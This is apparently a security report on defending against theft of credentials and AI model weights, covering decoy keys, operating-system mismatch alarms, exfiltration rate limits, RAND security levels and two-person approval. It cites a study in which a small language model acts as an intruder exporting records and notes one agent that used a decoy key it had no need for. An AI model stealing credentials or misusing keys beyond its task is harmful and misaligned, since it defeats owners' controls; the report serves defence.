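Owners easily overlook keys and access that an intruder has added. Wiz describes an intruder who added a second access key to a real administrator's account, where it looked like the administrator's own. Another intruder changed a Google Cloud organisation's rules to admit an outside account, gave that account access to a project, and reversed both changes within thirty minutes. On PyPI, Trusted Publishers belong to projects, so removing a maintainer leaves any publisher that the maintainer registered in place.

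Grafana took almost 30 hours from confirming the theft to disabling the last credential the thief might have reached. It then froze most changes to its code for eight days while staff checked for tampering. Smaller organisations may find it less work to revoke everything at once, as Wang says LiteLLM decided to do in October.

### Noticing a stolen key in use

Grafana learned of the theft from the ransom demand, two days after the thief first used the credential. A decoy key might have alerted the company sooner, although *PHANTOM* cautions that attackers can tune scanning tools to skip keys that look artificial.

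Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested what decoys add to ordinary security. The intruder was a small language model that tried to export records from a mock service. Each setting had 20 trials:

| Setting | Successful exports | Intruder cut off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The service leaks a real key | 20 | 0 |
| The owner has closed the leak | 0 | 0 |
| A decoy key replaces the leaked one | 0 | 19 |

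Closing the leak prevented the theft, and the decoy only identified the intruder. The model had instructions on where to look, so it was likely to find the decoy. In two earlier runs with a different model, the decoys were next to a real leak, and the model took the real key without touching them. The experiment used one artificial service and small models, so a human thief or a stronger model might behave differently.

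Ghifiardi also found that legitimate AI agents can trigger decoy alarms, which is a problem for laboratories that use them. In one run, an agent used the decoy even though it already had the right key, and the system cut the agent off. A decoy alarm is therefore a strong sign of trouble but not proof of a thief, and a temporary block is safer than a permanent one.

Wiz describes a way to detect stolen credentials without a decoy. Amazon's Python library reports the operating system of the computer it runs on with each request. In one theft Wiz investigated, AWS's logs showed a Linux machine's credentials being used from Windows, and a machine's own credentials should never be used on another system. Wiz's second sign is a marker showing that someone loaded the credentials into a script by hand. Wiz says the two signs together almost never cause a false alarm, but it doesn't publish the number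 of cases behind that judgement. A thief who also uses Linux would not produce the mismatch in operating systems.

### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are large, so an owner can slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave. The transfer time is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed. A terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes 8,000 seconds at 1 gigabit per second and 800,000 seconds at 10 megabits per second. The last column uses a much stricter limit that RAND gives as an example, 400 kilobytes an hour.

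| What the thief copies | 1 gigabit per second | 10 megabits per second | 400 kilobytes per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-terabyte model | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 285 years |
| The same model compressed to a quarter | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 71 years |
| 14-gigabyte model | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 4 years |
| 100 keys of 100 bytes each | Instant | Instant | 90 seconds |

Limiting connection speed helps only if someone notices the copying before it finishes. The intruder in LiteLLM's October attack went unnoticed for more than ten days, long enough to copy a terabyte at 10 megabits per second. A speed limit gives small models almost no protection and keys none. According to RAND's follow-up report, ideas about how to train a model can also leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen.

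The limit also has to cover every route to the weights. If a company keeps a copy in an ordinary cloud bucket, a thief with the right key can download it directly from the cloud provider, bypassing any limit on the company's own network.

RAND sorts its recommendations into five security levels. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and many insiders. One of its several options for letting researchers work with model weights is a connection with a cap on data transfer, which could be less than 1% of the weights' size per year. Level 4 is meant to stop most operations by state-backed groups. It extends the cap to all connections and requires hardware to enforce it, for example at 5% of the weights' size per year.

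Some of RAND's figures are inconsistent. It describes 400 kilobytes an hour as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 890. It also suggests allowing each researcher a gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 accounts, which together could copy a terabyte in 20 months. RAND advises owners to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its files, which would cut the time to two months or less. Anyone who adopts the quota should therefore first set a limit on the total output for all accounts.

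Anthropic announced its first limits on outgoing data in May 2025. It called them preliminary and hoped to eventually lower the rates enough that a thief would struggle to copy the model weights before being caught. Its February 2026 report still lists the limits but doesn't give the rates. According to the commentary on the August report, that report lists the same ten security controls, but Anthropic removed its caveats on six of them from the public version without saying which six. Outsiders can't tell from these reports how strict the limits are.

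### Approval by two people

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights. RAND's level 3 is stricter and requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights. It also requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code, a rule that no one can bypass.

The October attack on LiteLLM shows why the last condition matters, since the intruder could have used the stolen owner token to switch the rule off. Approval by two people protects against one dishonest employee or one stolen account, but a thief who steals several accounts can propose a change from one and approve it from another. At level 4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours between a proposed change and its approval, so that an attacker can't finish overnight. LiteLLM's intruder went from changing the pipeline to publishing malware in about 90 minutes.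 A day's wait would have given the staff a chance to see the change, as long as the intruder couldn't use the owner token to cancel the wait too.

Neither RAND nor Anthropic promises protection against every attacker. Anthropic's current controls are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or nation states with new methods of attack. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading AI companies are somewhere between RAND's levels 2 and 3. The companies don't publish their levels, so this is one person's guess.

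### How strong the evidence is for each defence

This ranking covers theft of tokens and keys. It reflects the quality of the public evidence, not how much each defence would help a particular organisation.

| Rank | Defence | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Complete revocation | Services refuse revoked secrets by design, and thieves used missed credentials at Aqua Security, LiteLLM and Grafana |
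| 2 | Short-lived credentials | Many thieves waited longer than an hour, but the TanStack attacker needed only minutes |
| 3 | Narrow permissions | Platform rules and several cases of damage from broad tokens, but no measured comparison |
| 4 | Decoy keys, as an alarm | Several field experiments and one small controlled study |
| 5 | Hardware-held keys | Good evidence against phishing and stolen passwords, little against copied tokens |
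| 6 | Wrong operating system, as an alarm | One company's investigations |
| 7 | Limits on outgoing data, approval by two people and approved networks | Expert judgement |

The defences in the last row matter most for frontier models, but no public case shows any of them stopping a theft of model weights. RAND based its recommendations mainly on interviews with 32 experts, who disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others found them ineffective and very disruptive. The experts also disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights, and many doubted that decoys work at all. The transfer times come from simple arithmetic, but nobody outside the companies knows whether their staff would notice a thief within 9.3 days.
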